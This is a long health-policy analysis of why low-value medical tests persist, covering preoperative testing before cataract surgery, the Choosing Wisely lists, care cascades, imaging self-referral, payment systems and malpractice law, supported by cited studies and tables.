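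Imaging and laboratory tests made up more than half of the 626 services, whereas tests were less than 4% of the reversals that Herrera-Perez and colleagues found. Doctors evidently doubted many tests that researchers had seldom studied in trials. In an editorial published with the Anthem study, David Howard and Cary Gross wrote that societies had listed many services precisely because nobody had tested them in trials. They warned that this weakens the advice, since doctors are more likely to abandon a practice when good evidence shows that it fails.

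Zadro and colleagues checked their international collection of Choosing Wisely recommendations for signs that medical societies were protecting their members' income. They counted a treatment as income-generating if doctors performed it as a separate, scheduled procedure for a fee, such as an operation. Of the 552 recommendations against treatments that they could classify, 98 (17.8%) concerned income-generating treatments. The proportion was 15.6% for treatments that the society's own members provided and 40.4% for treatments that they did not.

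Of the 98 recommendations about income-generating treatments that Zadro and colleagues counted, 79 applied to the societies' own members, which contradicts their conclusion that such recommendations mostly target non-members. Societies were more likely to choose an income-generating treatment when criticising other specialties, but this comparison depends on only 47 recommendations aimed at non-members, and the people who sorted them agreed only moderately on who counted as a non-member. Surgical societies, which have the most income to lose from giving up operations, were the most likely to list income-generating treatments (45.5%).

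Some individual choices look more evasive than the averages suggest. Twenty-three societies advised against imaging for low back pain. Eight societies that included orthopaedic surgeons published 48 recommendations, only nine of them about low-value surgery. Vikas Saini, the president of the Lown Institute, complained that societies had picked fruit hanging so low that it was "lying on the ground". Gorski thought two toxicology societies had acted in their own interest by rejecting homeopathy and a discredited urine test while ignoring the overuse of ordinary laboratory tests, which is probably far more common.

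But a society can reasonably list a service that earns its members nothing. A family doctor is not paid for ordering a back scan but decides whether the patient has one, so advice about the scan has to reach that doctor as well as the radiologist who profits. The same is true of an eye surgeon who sends a cataract patient for blood tests that a laboratory bills for. A high share of revenue-neutral recommendations would be a fault only if societies had chosen them over more wasteful services, and nobody has measured how often that happened.

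The wording of the lists was also a weakness. Zadro and colleagues found that 41.9% of the recommendations contained qualifications such as "don't routinely" or "unless necessary". One recommendation is not to transfuse stable intensive-care patients whose haemoglobin is above 7 g/dL, so anyone can check whether doctors complied. Another is to avoid routine transfusion for sickle cell disease without an appropriate reason, which leaves each doctor to decide what counts as appropriate. Societies hedged more often when income was at stake (49.4% against 42.0%), but the difference could be chance. Some hedging is justified, because most low-value tests are useful to some patients. However, only 55 of the 1,210 recommendations against a service offered an alternative.

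### The campaign's defence

The campaign's leaders say that its purpose was to get doctors and patients talking. Wolfson told Healio that the foundation had asked societies to think primarily about patient safety, not their members' revenue, and that most of the recommendations had promoted conversations about overuse. Eve Kerr, a researcher at the US Department of Veterans Affairs who had called for more rigorous lists, agreed that the campaign had achieved this first aim. She told LaPointe that within five years physician leaders had come to accept that patients receive too much unwarranted care. Even Saini calls the campaign an important icebreaker.

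This is a fair reply to anyone who expected voluntary lists to transform medicine in 18 months, but it is a less convincing account of the campaign's aims. Wolfson himself said in Chief Healthcare Executive's *Are Doctors Choosing Wisely Yet?* that full success would greatly reduce overuse and, as a by-product, save close to $200 billion a year.

The foundation's surveys also show no sign that the campaign made it easier for physicians to talk to patients about avoiding low-value services, though it clearly changed what medical leaders and journals discussed. In 2014, 42% of physicians said these conversations had become harder. In 2017, 46% said so, again a difference that could be due to chance.

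According to Guts and Growth (2022), a gastroenterology blog, Rourke admitted in her essay that she still practises low-value care, probably every week. She proposed reworking the campaign. Niloofar Latifi and colleagues, in an editorial published with the analysis of the 626 recommendations, doubted that better lists would help at all, because they thought low-value care comes from fee-for-service payment and a medical culture that values testing even without evidence of benefit.

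## Professional reasons for continued testing

Many doctors who order routine tests before minor surgery think the tests are unnecessary. When researchers ask why they order them anyway, a common answer is that another doctor wants the results.

### Ordering tests for someone else

Bass, Steinberg and colleagues (1995), in *Do Ophthalmologists, Anesthesiologists, and Internists Agree About Preoperative Testing in Healthy Patients*, surveyed random samples of American ophthalmologists, anaesthetists and internists (specialists in adult medicine) who had cared for cataract patients in 1991. Response rates were 82%, 76% and 44% respectively. At least 70% of the ophthalmologists said they frequently or always ordered a blood count, tests of blood salts and an electrocardiogram for patients with no history of major illness. Yet between 32% and 80% of respondents, presumably depending on the test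 and specialty, thought such tests unnecessary. As reasons for testing, respondents cited hospital rules and the risk of lawsuits, and many in each specialty believed that one of the other two required the tests. Many also saw the visit as a chance to screen for unrelated disease.

The anaesthetists, who deal with many of the problems that arise during an operation, were the least likely to order chest X-rays. A third of them frequently or always ordered one, compared with half of the ophthalmologists. If ophthalmologists were ordering X-rays to satisfy anaesthetists, they were overestimating how much anaesthetists wanted them.

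In 1995 doctors could also say that nobody had tested the practice properly. Six of the survey's ten authors then worked on the large trial that settled the question for cataract surgery in 2000, but people interviewed since have given much the same reasons for continued testing.

Patey, Islam and colleagues (2012), in *Anesthesiologists’ and surgeons’ perceptions about routine pre-operative testing in low-risk patients*, interviewed 11 anaesthetists and five surgeons in Ontario. They asked about chest X-rays and electrocardiograms for healthy patients having minor operations, such as cataract removal or keyhole knee surgery. Fifteen of the 16 knew of guidelines on such testing, and all 16 said ordering a test was very easy. Six admitted ordering tests they considered unnecessary because a more cautious colleague might be on duty on the day of surgery.

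Stopping a test was harder. Anaesthetists hesitated to cancel a surgeon's order in case the surgeon had a reason they didn't know about, and often the patient had already been tested by the time the anaesthetist saw them.

In *Barriers to reducing preoperative testing for low-risk surgical procedures*, Hall, Pike and colleagues (2022) asked seven surgeons, five anaesthetists and five nurses in Newfoundland similar questions. All 17 said they were comfortable not ordering the tests for low-risk patients, and 16 said their colleagues shared their opinions. But 12 said other clinicians led them to order more tests. One surgeon used to order everything so that the anaesthetists would have no grounds for cancelling surgery.

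Both statements can be true if a few cautious people influence everyone else's decisions. A clinician who wants to avoid trouble will order a test when

q × C > h

where q is the chance that a colleague will insist on the test, C is the trouble caused by a cancelled operation, and h is the trouble of ordering. Suppose one anaesthetist in ten insists on an electrocardiogram and the clinic doesn't know who will be on duty. Then q is 0.1, and h is close to zero because ordering takes one tick on a form. The clinic will test every patient, although nine anaesthetists in ten don't want the result. Nobody has measured these quantities, but the sum shows why persuading most doctors may not be enough.

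In some Newfoundland hospitals, it was unclear who had decided to order tests. Five interviewees said that tests went out in a surgeon's name without the surgeon having ordered them, and one surgeon's secretary ordered them using a stamp of the surgeon's signature. Laboratories then sent the results to the surgeon, so the anaesthetist, whom the tests were meant to help, did not always see them.

American family doctors have similar complaints about cataract surgery. *Routine preoperative assessment for cataract surgery is a source of frustration* is based on interviews held in northern New England in 2023. The interviews were about communication before surgery in general, but six of the nine primary care clinicians brought up cataract patients without being asked. They resented the assessments that eye clinics requested, sometimes with an electrocardiogram and blood tests, and one spoke of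 rubber-stamping everybody. None of the six knew that Medicare had dropped its 30-day rule more than three years earlier. Some patients needed a second assessment a few weeks after the first because they were having the other eye done. The paper covers only the primary care side, so we can't tell whether the eye surgeons wanted the assessments themselves or also thought Medicare still required them.

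### How far to trust the stated reasons

Saying that a colleague wants the test is a convenient explanation, because it lets a doctor agree with the guideline and still order the test. Patey and colleagues acknowledge that their interviews record what clinicians think might influence them and don't establish what does.

The way researchers recruited participants adds to the doubt. In the Canadian studies, clinicians suggested others to interview. People willing to discuss unnecessary tests for half an hour may well order fewer of them than average, and Hall and colleagues did not check how often their participants ordered tests. The researchers also judged a reason's importance partly by how many people mentioned it, but a reason that everyone mentions may have little effect on what they do.

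*Beyond guideline knowledge* (Jasaui, Mortazhejri and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 16 clinicians in Alberta, whose answers were not always consistent. Half said that other people's opinions rarely or never influenced their ordering, yet seven said that clinicians ordered tests to prevent a cancelled operation or later complications. Two said they ordered tests to justify the consultation. One internist, who could not see why a surgeon had referred a healthy patient, assumed he was missing something and ordered an electrocardiogram.

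Records of what doctors ordered provide a partial check. Patey and colleagues support the anaesthetists' account by citing a study at the Ottawa Hospital, where surgeons had ordered 80% of the tests that broke the provincial guidance. They also cite a study of 50 Ontario hospitals in which the share of low-risk patients who had a chest X-ray, an electrocardiogram or both ranged from under 1% to 98%. Individual doctors' temperaments would largely average out within a hospital, so a range that wide suggests that local rules and habits matter a great deal. The differences between ophthalmologists that UCSF reported from the Medicare claims also suggest this.

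Interviews are especially weak evidence on lawsuits and money. Only two of the 17 people interviewed in Newfoundland said doctors sometimes ordered tests to avoid legal trouble. That fear may be rare in Canada, or people may not like to admit it.

### Why experience does not correct the habit

A doctor can't tell from individual patients that the tests make no difference, even after a few hundred operations.

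Suppose an eye surgeon performs 500 cataract operations a year. At the rate Schein and colleagues found, about 16 of her patients will have a medical complication around the time of surgery, whether or not she orders tests. Each patient falls into one of four groups, depending on whether the surgeon ordered tests and whether the patient had a complication.

| | No complication (about 484 a year) | Complication (about 16 a year) |
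|---|---|---|
| She ordered tests | Testing seems prudent | She did everything she could |
| She did not order tests | Nothing to remember | Perhaps a test would have caught it |

None of these outcomes would suggest to her that the tests are useless. If she always orders them, she has no untested patients to compare. If she stops for a year, she could easily see 12 or 20 complications by chance alone. She would probably attribute 12 to luck, but 20 might well persuade her to start testing again.

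Abnormal results make the tests look even more useful. A surgeon who finds one may call in another doctor or start a treatment. The patient then does well, as about 97% would have done anyway, and the test appears to have prevented harm. She can remember the patients whose abnormalities she found, but she can't tell which patients would have done just as well without the test.

The cataract trial provides some evidence of this effect. *Is Preoperative Medical Testing Needed for Cataract Surgery?* (Kirchner, 2000) reports that physicians reviewed the complications and judged whether testing beforehand might have made each one less likely or less severe. Among patients who had no routine tests, they thought so for 5.9% of the complications during surgery and 16.4% of those afterwards, or about 30 of some 300. A doctor who had skipped the tests and whose patient then had one of those 30 complications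 would have reasonable grounds for regret. But the tested group had just as many complications overall, so even if some of the individual judgements were right, any benefit was too small to appear in a comparison of nearly 20,000 operations.

One bad case can also set a doctor's habits for years. An anaesthetist in Ontario told Patey and colleagues about a case from junior training, when the anaesthetist saw changes on a patient's electrocardiogram only after putting the patient to sleep. The anaesthetist has looked at every patient's tracing since. An internist in Alberta worried that a patient might return six months after surgery with a lung cancer that an X-ray would have shown.

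Doctors also judge a complication more harshly when it follows a change in what they do. Lawday, Mattick and Bethune (2024), in *Does randomised evidence alter clinical practise?*, interviewed nine surgeons at one English hospital about a 2015 trial in which closing abdominal incisions with smaller stitches led to fewer hernias. Four years after the trial, three of the nine used the smaller stitches routinely, three occasionally and three not at all. One said he would be "mortified" if he switched and a patient's wound then came apart, although wounds also come apart after the usual technique. The study is only indirect evidence about tests, because these surgeons were deciding whether to adopt a practice. The interviewer was also a junior colleague they knew well, which may have affected their answers. But a doctor who stops ordering electrocardiograms would have the same fear, because everyone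 can see what changed before the complication.

### Evidence and agreement

If experience can't correct doctors, trials have to, and a lack of evidence is the barrier that articles on de-implementation mention most often. Parsons Leigh, Sypes and colleagues (2022), in *Determinants of the de-implementation of low-value care*, collected 172 articles published up to October 2016 and recorded every barrier and aid to stopping a practice that the articles mentioned. Of the 437 mentions of barriers, 90 (21%) concerned a lack of credible evidence that the practice was of low value. Entrenched norms and clinicians' resistance to change came next with 43 (10%), followed by patients' demands with 28. Of the 280 mentions of aids, 43 (15%) concerned collaboration and communication among the people affected, and 33 (12%) concerned credible evidence.

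These figures show how often authors raised a point, not how large its effect was. Ninety-six of the articles reported no original research, and 64 of those were editorials, letters, web pages or news items. The researchers then interviewed 17 doctors, nurses and managers in Alberta's intensive care units, who raised 23 of the 29 distinct barriers. The researchers sorted the interviews using the list they had drawn from the articles, so this overlap is weaker evidence than it would be if they had sorted the interviews independently.

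Good evidence was not enough to end routine testing before cataract surgery, which continued long after the trial. Clinicians have more reason to complain about the evidence for other minor operations. Five of the 16 clinicians in Ontario wanted better proof that low-risk patients don't need tests. The trial of other day surgery that Patey and colleagues cite had 1,057 patients, too few to rule out a small effect on rare complications. In Alberta, three of the 16 clinicians thought the evidence behind the guidelines was poor, and five said they did not know all of it.

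More trials may not satisfy every doubter. One of the English surgeons dismissed the stitching trial because he used neither of the two techniques it compared. His objection may have been sound, but few trials match every surgeon's practice.

The emphasis on collaboration fits the interviews better. No single clinician can stop a test that a surgeon, a nurse, a secretary or a standard form can order. Fifteen of the 17 people in Newfoundland thought that shared guidelines and getting everyone to agree would help, and seven of the 16 in Ontario wanted a policy that took ordering away from surgeons. Some Ontario clinicians said that their hospitals already barred routine tests before low-risk surgery. Such a rule prevents one cautious anaesthetist from cancelling an operation for lack of a test that the hospital doesn't allow.

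### How much better-informed doctors might help

Jasaui and colleagues recommend moving away from measures that aim to improve doctors' knowledge, arguing that guidelines alone have not reduced needless testing. But in their own data from one Canadian health system, the share of low-risk patients who had a needless electrocardiogram or chest X-ray was 17.9% in 2012–13 and 18.9% in 2015–16, then fell to 11.7% by 2019–20. Use can therefore drop by about a third in a few years, though the figures don't show what caused the fall.

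ABIM's *Study associates higher LKA scores with lower use of low-value services* (2026) describes a larger study of the value of doctors' knowledge, published that July. It covered 7,089 American general internists and their nearly 900,000 Medicare patients. The internists were taking the board's Longitudinal Knowledge Assessment, which sends doctors 30 questions every quarter for five years and explains the answers. The researchers divided the internists into four equal groups by first-year score and checked which patients received any of 25 low-value services.

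| Type of low-value service | Patients of the lowest-scoring quarter | Patients of the highest-scoring quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the 25 | 31.0% | 28.6% |
| Diagnostic or preventive tests | 10.4% | 8.7% |
| Cancer screening | 13.8% | 12.3% |
| Imaging | 13.8% | 13.2% |

Two tests accounted for much of the difference. One measures the thyroid hormone T3 in people already known to have an underactive thyroid, and the other screens men of 75 or over for prostate cancer.

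The association between knowledge and ordering may not be causal. Almanac's *Low-value Services and Longitudinal Knowledge Assessment Performance* (2026) notes that its design was cross-sectional, so it compared different doctors over the same period and did not follow the same doctors as their knowledge improved. The figures are adjusted, but high scorers may still work in better-organised practices or see patients who ask for fewer tests. Most of the authors work for ABIM, which runs the assessment and has an interest in showing that it matters.

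Even if the whole difference were due to knowledge, it would be small. If the lowest-scoring quarter had ordered like the highest, 28.6% of their patients would still have received a low-value service, more than nine-tenths as many as before. If every internist had done so, the overall share would have fallen from about 30% to 28.6%. ABIM estimates that 80,000 fewer Medicare patients a year would have received such a service, a worthwhile reduction that would still leave most of the problem. Knowledge could have a larger effect than the scores suggest, because a year of quiz answers measures a doctor's knowledge only roughly, and rough measures tend to weaken an association.

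Doctors' own reports are much more optimistic. In ABIM's *Survey finds many physicians report learning and changing patient care* (2025), 73% of general internists taking the assessment said it had led them to change, or intend to change, their care of patients. That figure includes doctors who only intended to change, and the changes may have involved treatments or illnesses that the 25 services don't cover.

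Education probably works best when one doctor makes the decision. For example, an internist who learns that a T3 test is pointless can stop ordering it right away. But if he learns the same about an electrocardiogram before cataract surgery, the eye clinic will still ask for one, and the interviews suggest that he probably knew already.

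## What payment and the law do to testing

Medicare pays an internist about $50 for the electrocardiogram that an eye clinic wants before cataract surgery. An internist who refuses to do it earns nothing and may have to argue with the clinic. Government rules and fear of a lawsuit may also push the internist to do the test. Researchers' estimates of some of these effects range from very large to barely detectable.

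### Payment for each service

Fee-for-service pays doctors for each test or procedure they perform, so a doctor who does more earns more. The incentive is weaker for an eye surgeon who orders blood tests when a laboratory bills for them.

The surgeon can still gain by leaving the examination to a family doctor, which saves time. Medicare pays a single "global" fee for a cataract operation, which covers the surgeon's examination on the day of surgery or the day before. If a family doctor does the examination instead, Medicare pays the family doctor separately and the surgeon still receives the full fee. In *Routine preoperative assessment for cataract surgery is a source of frustration*, one primary care clinician complained that surgeons were "offloading a piece of their global fee". The clinician acknowledged earning money from these visits but thought them useless.

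This arrangement may help explain why, in the 2011 Medicare claims, spending before cataract surgery rose more on office visits than on tests, though some of those visits were required.

### What follows an electrocardiogram

The follow-up care that a test sets off, called a care cascade, can cost far more than the test. Ganguli, Lupo and colleagues (2019) measured this for cataract surgery in *Prevalence and Cost of Care Cascades After Low-Value Preoperative Electrocardiogram*. In a 20% sample of traditional Medicare, they found 110,183 patients aged 66 or over, without known heart disease, who had the operation in the year to June 2015. Of these, 12,408 had an electrocardiogram that the claim recorded as preoperative. The other 97,775 had no heart test before surgery.

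Three doctors and two consulting cardiologists defined the tests, treatments, visits and diagnoses that an abnormal tracing could plausibly lead to. The researchers counted these events in both groups over 90 days. The last column of the table adjusts for age, sex, race, other illnesses and similar differences between the groups.

| Per 100 patients, unless stated | Electrocardiogram | No heart test | Adjusted difference |
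|---|---|---|---|
| All tests, treatments, visits and hospital stays | 50.4 | 37.0 | 10.9 |
| Further heart tests | 29.5 | 19.9 | 8.0 |
| First visits to a heart specialist | 2.7 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Cardiac catheterisations | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| Spending on these events, per patient | $1,789 | $1,201 | $565 |

Most of the events would have happened anyway, since older people often see heart specialists. Some of the heart tests between the electrocardiogram and the operation may have been routine preoperative tests. When the researchers excluded those tests, the difference fell from 10.9 events per 100 patients to 5.1, though the difference in spending hardly changed.

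The extra spending extrapolates to about $35 million a year across all of traditional Medicare, compared with $3.3 million for the electrocardiograms. Nearly $11 of further care followed each dollar spent on the test. The confidence interval for spending per patient implies a national total between $22 million and $48 million.

Even that range is right only if the electrocardiograms caused the difference, and there is a reason to doubt that they did. Patients who had one cost Medicare $1,707 more in total over the 90 days, three times the difference in heart-related care. An electrocardiogram can hardly have led to the other $1,100 or so, which went to care outside the list of plausible consequences. Ganguli and colleagues suggest that cascades may have spread in unexpected ways or that these patients had medical needs the claims did not record. The second explanation seems more likely, and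 if it is right, the $35 million is also too high.

Other choices made the total smaller. The researchers counted an electrocardiogram only if its code marked it as preoperative, which gave a rate of 11%, although earlier work suggested that more than a quarter of cataract patients might have one. They also left out new prescriptions and anything that happened after 90 days. The $35 million figure is best read as a rough estimate that could be too high or too low.

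Some of the burden falls on patients too. The adjusted difference in catheterisations, in which a doctor threads a tube into the heart, amounts to about 90 extra procedures a year across traditional Medicare. Some of the follow-up care may have helped. Ganguli and colleagues did not try to separate useful services from useless ones, and the randomised trial of cataract testing followed patients for only a week after surgery.

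It is harder to show that payment caused the cascades. The odds of a cascade were 26% higher when a heart specialist performed the electrocardiogram than when a primary care doctor did, and they rose with the number of cardiologists in the area. Specialists who earn money from further tests might well order more of them, but patients with suspected heart trouble are also more likely to see a specialist.

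Cascades also happen outside eye surgery. *Assessment of Prevalence and Cost of Care Cascades After Routine Testing* reports them after electrocardiograms and urine tests given to healthy older people at Medicare's annual wellness visit.

### Doctors who own the scanner

The financial incentive is clearest when the doctor who orders a test also owns the machine. A practice that buys or leases a scanner makes

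annual profit = n × (f − c) − F

where n is the number of scans, f is the fee for each, c is the extra cost of doing one more, and F is the fixed yearly cost of the machine. Suppose the machine costs $200,000 a year, the fee is $400 and one more scan costs $50. The practice loses money until it has done about 570 scans, and every scan after that adds $350. A doctor who sends patients to somebody else's scanner earns nothing from the scan, however many patients need one.

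Medicare's fees make owning an imaging machine worthwhile because most of the payment goes to whoever runs it. In 2010, 79% of the fee for a pelvic CT scan with contrast dye was for performing the scan, and 21% was for interpreting the images.

That example comes from *Higher Use of Advanced Imaging Services by Providers Who Self-Refer* (2012), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. GAO studied doctors who began to refer patients to a scanner in which they had a financial interest, a practice called self-referral. Some had bought or leased a machine, and others had joined a group that already had one. GAO compared their referrals in 2008, before the change, with those in 2010, after it.

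| Doctors | MRI referrals per doctor, 2008 | MRI referrals per doctor, 2010 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Began self-referring in 2009 | 25.1 | 42.0 | +67% |
| Never self-referred | 20.6 | 19.2 | −7% |
| Already self-referring | 47.0 | 45.4 | −3% |

The new scanner owners went from referring slightly more patients for scans than doctors without a scanner to referring almost as many as established owners. Scan referrals were becoming slightly less common among all other doctors, so a general trend toward more imaging can't explain the rise.

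In 2010, self-referrers ordered an average of 36.4 MRI scans each, compared with 14.4 for other doctors. GAO found that the gap persisted when it separated doctors by practice size, specialty, or urban or rural location. Among doctors with more than 500 Medicare patients, self-referrers ordered an average of 71 MRI scans and the others 30.

A practice that expects to need more scans is more likely to buy a scanner, so ownership may be partly a result of demand. GAO also had no information on whether any particular scan was necessary. But to account for the whole change, expected demand would have had to grow by two-thirds in two years while other doctors' referrals fell. That seems unlikely, and GAO's judgement that financial incentives were probably a major factor is reasonable.

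Defenders of self-referral say it speeds up diagnosis and saves patients a second trip. GAO cites Medicare's payment advisers, who found that patients had their MRI or CT scan on the same day as an office visit less than a quarter of the time. For brain MRIs, the figure was 8.4%.

GAO estimated that self-referral led to about 400,000 extra scans in 2010, costing Medicare $109 million, or only 2.6% of the $4.2 billion paid for such scans under its physician fee schedule. Self-referral has a large effect on each doctor who does it, but only about 9% of the doctors who referred anyone for an MRI scan were self-referrers.

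Cutting the fee did little to reduce scanning. From 2007 Congress stopped Medicare from paying more for certain scans in doctors' offices than it paid hospital outpatient departments. Medicare's spending on MRI scans in offices and independent centres fell by 35% that year, from $2.43 billion to $1.58 billion. Growth in the number of scans slowed from 8% the year before, but the total still rose slightly, from 3.00 million to 3.05 million, and the number that doctors referred to themselves rose by 11%. One possible reason is that a doctor who owns a scanner still profits from ordering another scan as long as the fee exceeds the cost of doing it, even if the profit is smaller than before.

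### Doctors on a salary

Fee-for-service payment is probably not the main reason for useless tests, because salaried doctors order them often too. In the Veterans Health Administration, which pays salaries, Mudumbai and colleagues found low-value tests before nearly half of cataract operations. *Frequency and costs of low-value preoperative tests for patients undergoing low-risk procedures* found a similar rate in the same system in 2019, when 49.3% of 178,775 very minor procedures followed at least one screening test.

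Pickering, Zhao and colleagues (2022) made a closer comparison in *Assessment of Care Cascades Following Low-Value Prostate-Specific Antigen Testing Among Veterans*. They studied 300,393 male veterans aged 75 or over who were enrolled in both the veterans' system and traditional Medicare. None had a history of prostate cancer or a raised result on the PSA test, the blood test used to screen for it. Screening at that age is widely regarded as low-value. The researchers weighted the groups so that men tested through each system resembled the untested men in age, illness, distance from a veterans' hospital and other recorded characteristics.

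Men tested through Medicare had 39.3 more follow-up services per 100 over the next six months than men who had no test, and men tested through the veterans' system had 31.2 more. A direct comparison of the two tested groups found a difference of 9.9 services per 100, mostly visits to urologists, the specialists who treat prostate disease.

If payment explained the whole difference, a cascade under fee-for-service would be about a quarter larger than one under salaries. But payment may explain less than that. Pickering and colleagues suggest that men may find it easier to see a urologist outside the veterans' system. About half of the repeat PSA tests among men first tested through Medicare took place in the veterans' system, perhaps because its doctors didn't know about the earlier test or wanted to check it. Poor communication between the two systems, rather than payment, would explain some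 of those repeats.

Salaries do not seem to have limited initial testing. About twice as many of these men had the PSA test through the veterans' system as through Medicare (12.1% against 5.9%). Some of that gap may reflect where they usually saw a doctor, but salaries evidently did not stop doctors from ordering the test.

### A fixed price for each admission

Payers can also set one price for an entire admission, based on the patient's diagnosis group. Extra tests then cost the hospital money. But the hospital keeps whatever it doesn't spend, so it profits from admitting patients whose care costs less than the price.

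Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DRG payment, financial signals, and low-value hospitalizations in China*, studied low-value admissions at one large hospital in an eastern Chinese city that was among the first places to adopt DRG payment. They examined all 251,811 admissions from 2022 to 2024. They classed an admission as low-value if it was a stay of two days or less for a condition that guidelines say outpatient clinics can manage, if it was for a stable chronic illness or recovery and involved no major procedure, or if it was mainly a check-up, with laboratory tests and scans making up more than 80% of the cost.

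The share of low-value admissions rose from 3.45% in 2022 to 6.09% in 2024, and the insurance payments for them rose from 8.3 million yuan to 33.1 million. By 2024, check-ups made up 81% of the low-value cases. On average, payment for a check-up admission exceeded the hospital's direct medical costs by 789 yuan, while an ordinary admission lost the hospital 240 yuan, so hospitals had a financial reason to admit people for tests.

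The rise in check-up admissions is poor evidence that the payment system was responsible. The new payment method had been in place since 2018, and Wu and colleagues had no figures from before then. There were 920 check-up admissions in 2022, 730 in 2023 and 4,824 in 2024. An incentive that had not changed for years would not by itself produce such a jump. Wu and colleagues suggest a possible explanation: the hospital moved to a new campus in 2022 and then gradually bought large equipment. New equipment and a profitable price may have worked together, as the owner's formula would predict.

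Wu and colleagues also report that admissions costing far less than the average for their diagnosis group were much more likely to be low-value. This is partly because their definitions of low-value admissions select short stays and stays without major procedures, which tend to cost less. The association remained when they excluded check-up admissions, but the rules for the remaining cases also tend to select cheaper admissions.

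Ganguli and colleagues suggest including preoperative tests in a single payment for surgery, so that ordering them no longer brings in extra money. This might reduce testing before cataract operations, because whoever received the payment would bear the cost of each test. But the surgeon's global fee already covers an examination, and surgeons still send patients to family doctors who bill for it separately. A single payment would need to cover those outside doctors too.

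### Custom as a legal defence

Doctors often mention lawsuits when they explain why they order unnecessary tests. A patient who sues for negligence generally must show that the doctor fell below the legal standard of care and that this caused the harm. American courts have traditionally based this standard on what other doctors do. Healthcare Perspectives Blog's *A New Standard of Care for Medical Liability* (2025) quotes the older rule, which refers to methods that the doctor's branch of the profession has "generally recognized and accepted" as customary and proper.

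A standard like this protects doctors who order the tests their colleagues order, even if trials have shown that a test is useless. A doctor who stops ordering it while most colleagues continue loses that protection. Each doctor therefore has a reason to wait for the others, which can keep the test in use. If nearly all of them had already stopped, the same standard would protect those who didn't order it.

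Ordering a test takes almost no effort, so even a small legal risk can outweigh it, as can the risk that a colleague will cancel an operation.

For cataract surgery, though, the legal argument for testing is weaker than many doctors may assume. In the 2011 Medicare claims, nearly half the patients had no test in the month before the operation, so a surgeon who skipped the tests could point to many others who did the same. A patient would also have to show that the missing test caused the complication, but complications in the trial were equally common with and without testing. An expert might still say that a test would have helped, as the physicians who reviewed the trial's complications did in about 30 cases.

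### Military patients who cannot sue

Doctors' statements about lawsuits don't show how much the law changes their behaviour. To measure that, researchers need similar patients who differ in whether they can sue. *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018), from the National Bureau of Economic Research, explains that such settings are rare and summarises a study that found one in the US military's health system.

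Active-duty service members could not sue over negligent care at a military hospital, but family members treated there could, and every patient could sue a civilian hospital. Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, used this difference together with the closure of hospitals on military bases, which moved patients into civilian care for reasons unrelated to their health.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a base hospital closes and spending on inpatient care rises by 10% for family members and 14% for people on active duty. The family members could sue both before and after the move, so their 10% rise measures the effect of changing hospitals. People on active duty also gained the right to sue, so the extra four percentage points estimate the effect of that right.

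Frakes and Gruber found "suggestive evidence" that immunity from lawsuits reduced inpatient spending by 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. In the interview *Defensive Medicine is Real and Raises Health Care Costs*, one of them said that much of the effect appeared to come from fewer diagnostic tests. If so, liability increases testing by a larger percentage than it increases overall spending. According to the interview, the effect on national health spending is limited.

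Fear of lawsuits can also make doctors do less. According to MD+DI's *What If We Couldn't Sue Our Doctors for Malpractice?*, the same two researchers found that military doctors immune from lawsuits performed about 4% more caesarean sections. Gruber's explanation is that doctors who worry about harm from a procedure may avoid it. Blood tests almost never injure anyone, so doctors have little such reason to avoid them, and liability is more likely to increase blood tests than operations.

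Frakes and Gruber's military estimate describes inpatient care, but most cataract operations and the tests before them happen outside hospital wards. It also measures the effect of total immunity, which few legislatures would grant, so ordinary legal reforms would probably reduce testing by less. Ganguli and colleagues consider the evidence weak that such reforms reduce testing at all.

### The 2024 change in the legal standard

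The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes summaries of the law, called restatements, which courts often consult but don't have to follow. It approved its first restatement on medical malpractice on 21 May 2024, according to Practical Neurology's *Updated Medical Malpractice Legal Standards Detailed in New Report* (2025). The institute's announcement lists the document's fifteen sections, of which Section 5 defines the standard of care.

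Section 5 of the restatement requires the care, skill and knowledge "regarded as competent among similar medical providers", as quoted by Healthcare Perspectives Blog. Other doctors' views of competence still matter, but the standard is now "informed, but not determined, by" what they usually do, according to UNLV's *The Custom-Based Standard of Care*, a supplement to a law school casebook. *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice*, a 2025 *JAMA* article, adds that juries may sometimes override a customary practice that falls short of contemporary standards, and that the restatement supports the use of evidence-based guidelines.

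A surgeon who stopped routine tests could use this standard to argue that the trial and the guidelines matter more than local habit. The standard helps less where the guidelines are vague. The *JAMA* article notes that the restatement leaves open how courts should treat guidelines of differing quality. The Choosing Wisely lists often advise doctors only not to test "routinely", so a patient's lawyer could argue that the patient was an exception.

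The new standard could also increase testing. Jurors who are allowed to reject custom can decide that doctors customarily do too little, and they could see a cheap test that might have found something as an obvious precaution.

Any effect will probably take years to appear. State courts have to adopt the new wording case by case, and *Adaptation of Tort Law to Modern Health Care Delivery* raises the possibility that the common law's reliance on precedent slows such changes. Doctors would also have to hear of the change and believe it. No published measurement has yet shown an effect on testing.

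### Medicare's examination rule

Medicare used to require patients to see a doctor within the 30 days before surgery at an outpatient surgery centre. The rule did not require blood tests or electrocardiograms, but the doctor could order them. In late 2019 Medicare dropped the rule and left the assessment to each centre's policy and the operating doctor's judgement, asking that it be "tailored to the patient and the type of surgery being performed".

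In 2023, some doctors were still following the old limit, and none of the six New England clinicians knew that it no longer applied. One of them had asked a senior surgeon why a patient needed a second examination before surgery on the other eye, and the surgeon cited a rule. The surgeons then began scheduling the two operations closer together so that one examination would cover both.

The interviews can't show how common this is, and nobody has reported whether examinations or tests before cataract surgery fell after 2019. An examination is easier to justify than a battery of tests. The same article says it may help patients who are frail or who take blood-thinning drugs and need an injection around the eye, and Medicare's change still allows those examinations. If the surgery centres keep the old requirement in their own policies, abolishing the federal rule will have changed little.

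### How large each effect is

These studies measure different things, so their percentages don't form a simple ranking.

| Influence | Comparison | Difference found |
|---|---|---|
| Owning a scanner | Doctors before and after they began self-referring | MRI referrals rose 67%, while other doctors' fell |
| Fee-for-service instead of salaries | Veterans tested through Medicare or the veterans' system | 39 extra follow-up services per 100 men against 31 |
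| Fixed price per admission | One Chinese hospital in 2022 and 2024 | Low-value admissions rose from 3.45% to 6.09%, with no control group |
| Patients' right to sue | Military patients with and without the right | About 5% more inpatient spending |
| Medicare's examination rule | None | Unknown |

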